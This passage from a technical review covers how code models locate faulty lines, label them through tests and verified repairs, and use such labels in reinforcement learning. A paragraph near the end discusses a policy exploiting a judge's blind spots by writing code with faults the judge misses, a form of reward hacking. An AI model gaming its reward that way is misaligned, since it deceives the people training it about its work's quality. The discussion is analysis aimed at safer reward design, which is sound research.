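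Running the program helped to clear up such cases, but telling the models to gather evidence this way multiplied the number of tokens by 15 to 27 and the cost by 3.4 to 5. When running code was optional, GPT-6 Luna did so in only about 12% of its attempts on rewritten programs, yet it gained 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 when told to run code. Without running anything, it labelled 1,000 rewritten programs for about 32 cents.

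The accuracy figures count any line of the faulty statement as correct, and rewriting often split a statement over several lines. If only the line with the changed expression counts, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy on rewritten programs falls from 96.7% to 89.4%, and Qwen 3.8's from 97.9% to 96.4%. In a sample of 135 answers that named another line of the statement, the explanation identified the right fault in 133, but a training penalty on only the named line would still have missed the wrong expression.

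### What the models were told

The task was easier than labelling a policy's own programs. The faulty programs typically had 12 to 14 lines before rewriting, and their descriptions were precise. Each program had exactly one fault and was otherwise correct. Four of the five kinds of fault correspond to patterns that account for only a quarter of the bugs in a large collection from Python projects. Like PRLCoder's altered lines, these seeded faults don't include misunderstood tasks or missing checks.

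The prompt also included the fact that the program contained one bug. In training, this information has to come from the tests, which are sometimes wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, 520 fail their tests, and 40 of those are correct. A model that finds the faulty line 98% of the time would mislabel about 10 of the 480 incorrect programs. If it had to name a line in every failing program, it would also label a correct line as faulty in all 40 correct ones, so faulty tests would cause about four times as many wrong labels as the model's own mistakes.

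Daxerer and colleagues included no correct programs, so their results don't show how often a model would report a fault where there is none. A high score at finding known faults therefore doesn't show that a model can replace the tests that establish whether a program is faulty.

### Finding the line in a whole repository

In a large project, a model has to find the right file before it can find the faulty line, and it often starts from a bug report instead of a test. When Shi and colleagues compared localisation methods, they started from issue descriptions for the Python bugs and from information about failing tests for the Java bugs.

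In *ARISE*, Seddik, Seddik and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy at three levels on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from Python projects. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an older open model, and could search and open files. They then gave it a tool that traces where a variable got its value. For the `month_name` function described earlier, which crashes on line 3, tracing `month` would lead back to line 2, where the function reads the year by mistake.

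| First answer matches the developers' repair | File | Function | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 57% | 43% | 26% |
| Agent with ARISE | 67% | 60% | 41% |

With five guesses, the agent with ARISE named a repaired line for only 62% of the issues. Seddik and colleagues examined the 234 issues that the agent failed to repair and found that it had gone to the wrong file in 42% of them and to the wrong function in the right file in another 25%.

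Larger models find the right file more reliably, but they don't always find the relevant code within it. *SHERLOC* (2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, its system with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking named the right file first 84% of the time. For smaller chunks of code, the system found 39% of what it should have (recall), and 45% of what it picked out was relevant (precision).

*CuraLoc* (Warrier, Sankaran and White, 2026) tested how well a newer model, GPT-5.2, located faulty functions, methods and classes instead of lines. On 454 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model's first answer was fully correct 59.3% of the time. An answer counted as correct only if it covered everything the developers had edited, so the 119 tasks with several edited functions or classes could not count as successes. On the other 335 tasks, the first answer was correct about 80% of the time.

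These models are all weaker than GPT-6.1 Sol, which partly explains the gap between the results on repositories and on LeetCode programs. The scores also count only the lines the developers changed as faulty, although Shi and colleagues found that successful repairs of the same bug often change different lines. Labelling a policy's patch should be easier than finding a bug in a repository, because the policy's mistake is usually somewhere it edited, unless the patch left something out.

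### Labels from verified repairs

Another approach is to have a model repair a failing program and then run the tests on the result. The lines that the repair changed become the labels. Unlike a model's opinion about a line, the repair has to work. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, used this method to label programs written by two open models, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B, for problems from LiveCodeBench:

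1. A third model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, reads the task and the failing program and tries to correct it with as few edits as possible.
2. The system runs the benchmark's tests. It accepts the first repair that passes and gives up after four attempts.
3. A standard comparison tool aligns the tokens of the two versions. A line counts as faulty if the repair changed any of its tokens, ignoring spaces and comments.
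4. If the repair only inserts code, the next line of the original program counts as faulty.

These labels count a line as faulty if a repair changes it, which is the first of the four meanings. The faults come from the policy's own programs, which avoids the artificial mistakes in PRLCoder's training data.

The method works badly when the repair changes more than necessary. Suppose a repair of the `price` function from earlier corrects `n > 10` to `n >= 10` and also renames `total` to `cost`. The new name appears in the other three lines, so the method labels all four lines faulty, although only one was wrong. Undoing the changes one line at a time and rerunning the tests wouldn't fully solve this, because a program with two names for the same variable can crash. The renaming would have to be undone in all three lines at once.

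Large repairs were common. Qwen3-Coder's repaired programs averaged 25 lines, and 42% of their lines were labelled faulty, compared with 17% for GPT-OSS-20B. Some of these programs may have used the wrong algorithm and needed a rewrite, so a large repair doesn't always mean the labels are bad. Klassert built one version of the dataset that excluded repairs changing more than three lines. In a manual check of 100 labelled programs, the labels matched the location of the bug in nearly 90%.

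Many failing programs got no labels because the repair model could not fix them. It had fixed 80% of the programs in a trial of 1,000, but in the full dataset it found no repair for about half of Qwen3-Coder's failing programs. The labels therefore over-represent faults that are easy to repair, which may also be easier to locate.

Klassert used the labels to train probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. The best probe scored each token and gave each line the highest score of any of its tokens. On programs already known to be wrong, it ranked lines much better than chance:

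| Programs by | Ranking | Line labelled faulty in first place | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Probe | 61.6% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Random | 37.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Probe | 49.4% | 70.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Random | 19.4% | 38.4% |

Random ranking does well on Qwen3-Coder's programs because so many of their lines are labeled faulty. The probe's 80.5% is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the probe beats chance by more on GPT-OSS-20B's programs.

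The probes were much less useful when the data also included correct programs. They still gave a randomly chosen faulty line a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one about three quarters of the time. But most lines were correct, so any cut-off for calling a line faulty either flagged many correct lines or missed many faulty ones. Klassert suggests first checking whether the whole program is likely to be wrong, and only then ranking its lines. Tests can do the first step when they are available.

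Adding tests can change these labels in both directions. If a program has two faults and the original tests expose only one, a repair of that fault passes and the other faulty line gets the label "correct". A new test that exposes the second fault forces the repair model to fix both. A new test may also reject a clumsy repair and lead to a smaller one, which removes the label "faulty" from correct lines. If the new test has a wrong expected output, the repair model has to break correct code to pass, and the lines it breaks get the label "faulty".

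### Using tests to check a model's guesses

Tests can also check a model's ideas about what should be true partway through a program. In Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Enhancing Program Repair with Specification Guidance and Intermediate Behavioral Signals*, a language model reads the task and the faulty program and chooses several checkpoints. For each one, it writes conditions that should hold there if the program is correct. The system then runs the tests and computes two numbers for each condition:

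α = share of passing tests reaching the checkpoint in which the condition holds

β = share of failing tests reaching the checkpoint in which the condition holds

It keeps conditions with a high α and a low β. A broken condition then suggests that the fault is in the code leading up to the checkpoint. The median function, whose line 6 should set `m` to `x` instead of `y`, shows why both numbers are necessary. With the six tests from the earlier table, three possible conditions would score as follows:

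| Condition | α | β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| After line 6, `m` equals `x` | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | kept |
| After line 6, `m` is less than `z` | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | dropped, because it doesn't expose the fault |
| Before line 12, `m` equals `z` | 2 of 5 | 0 of 1 | dropped, because it is usually false in passing runs |

The third condition is simply wrong. Without α, the system would treat its failure as evidence of a fault.

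Coincidental correctness can make this filter drop a true condition. The function `f` from earlier should begin with `x = 2 + x` but multiplies `x` by 3 instead. The correct condition after line 1 is that `x` has grown by 2. The inputs 1 and 5 both pass, but the condition holds only for 1. For 5, `x` is 15 instead of 7, so α is 0.5. With a strict threshold, the system would discard the condition that identifies the fault.

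Tests can also reduce how much code a model has to read. Daxerer and colleagues describe SieveFL, which uses the coverage of failing tests and the meaning of the code to choose which methods a model should examine. It removed 79% of the candidate methods and about half of the input tokens without lowering the accuracy of the first answer.

### Training on a model's opinion of which code is at fault

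For tasks without reliable tests, a model's judgement may be the only available source of line labels. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to train a model to write interactive web applications. The method uses a rubric, which is a list of requirements such as "clicking this button opens a panel". The model being trained is Ling-3.0-Flash, which has 124 billion parameters. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and works out what it would do, without running it.

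The judge's findings determine both the reward and where to direct it. An application with a serious syntax error gets 0, and one that the judge thinks would not run gets 0.1. Otherwise,

reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P)

where P is the sum of the penalties for unmet requirements, capped just below 1. A broken core feature costs 0.25, for example, so an application with no other problems gets 0.8.

For each problem, the judge quotes the code it considers responsible. A program then finds the quotes in the application and looks for related code, such as the function around a quote or other code that changes the same variable. GRPO computes the advantage as usual, and the method multiplies it by a weight:

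| Code | Weight if the advantage is negative | Weight if the advantage is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted by the judge | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Related to a quote | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.2 |

When the advantage is −0.5, the quoted tokens get −1.5 and unrelated tokens get −0.5. When it is +0.5, the quoted tokens get +0.5 and unrelated tokens get +0.6. This largely avoids the problem in EGCA's formula, which can give a faulty block all of a positive advantage.

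Jin and colleagues compared several versions on MiniAppBench, a benchmark for such applications with its own scoring procedure:

| Training | Applications that passed |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.85% |
| With a reward only for meeting every requirement | 27.00% |
| With graded rewards | 33.00% |
| With graded rewards and weights | 41.25% |
| With graded rewards, always penalising the code the judge blames | 37.00% |

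The weights added 8.25 points, more than the graded rewards did. But they also increase the total size of the updates, and no run put the same weights on randomly chosen code, so part of the gain may come from stronger penalties rather than better-placed ones. The scores average eight evaluations of each model, but Jin and colleagues don't report repeated training runs.

They also acknowledge that the method identifies code that is likely responsible for the failure but doesn't prove that the code caused it. Tracing actions on a running page, as Wang and colleagues do, shows which code took part in an action. A judge can also point to code that should have run but didn't, though it has no code to quote if a feature is missing altogether.

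A better-controlled comparison found smaller gains on ordinary programming tasks. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with unit tests and with rubrics that a judge applied either to the whole response or to each step. Both versions used the same rubrics, judge and training data. Scoring each step rather than the whole response improved results by 0.18 to 1.47 points on four benchmarks. The smallest gain was on HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, so 0.18 points is less than one problem. The tests already supplied a good reward, which may have left less for the judge to add.

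The main risk is that a judge makes the same mistakes repeatedly and the policy learns to exploit them. The models that labelled double negatives as faulty made this kind of mistake, but penalising double negatives would do little harm because a policy can easily write conditions another way. It would be worse if the judge regularly missed a certain kind of fault, because a policy could get more reward by writing code with that fault. Jin and colleagues' system does not check the judge's labels against test results. Their policy did improve on benchmarks with separate scoring, so it did not only learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. But its pass rate on tool applications fell from 31.6% to 24.1%.

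When tests exist, it is safer to base the reward on them and use the model only to choose which lines get more of it. A mistake by the model can then penalize the wrong line, but it can't make a failing program count as a success. Kumar and colleagues use their helper model in roughly this way, and the policy did worse when they used the helper's critique as the reward.

Tests can check the choice of line as well. After a model labels a line as faulty, one could have it rewrite only that line and run the tests on the result. If the new program passes, the line is faulty in the sense that changing it alone is enough to pass the tests. If several attempts fail, training could spread the penalty over the whole program as usual.
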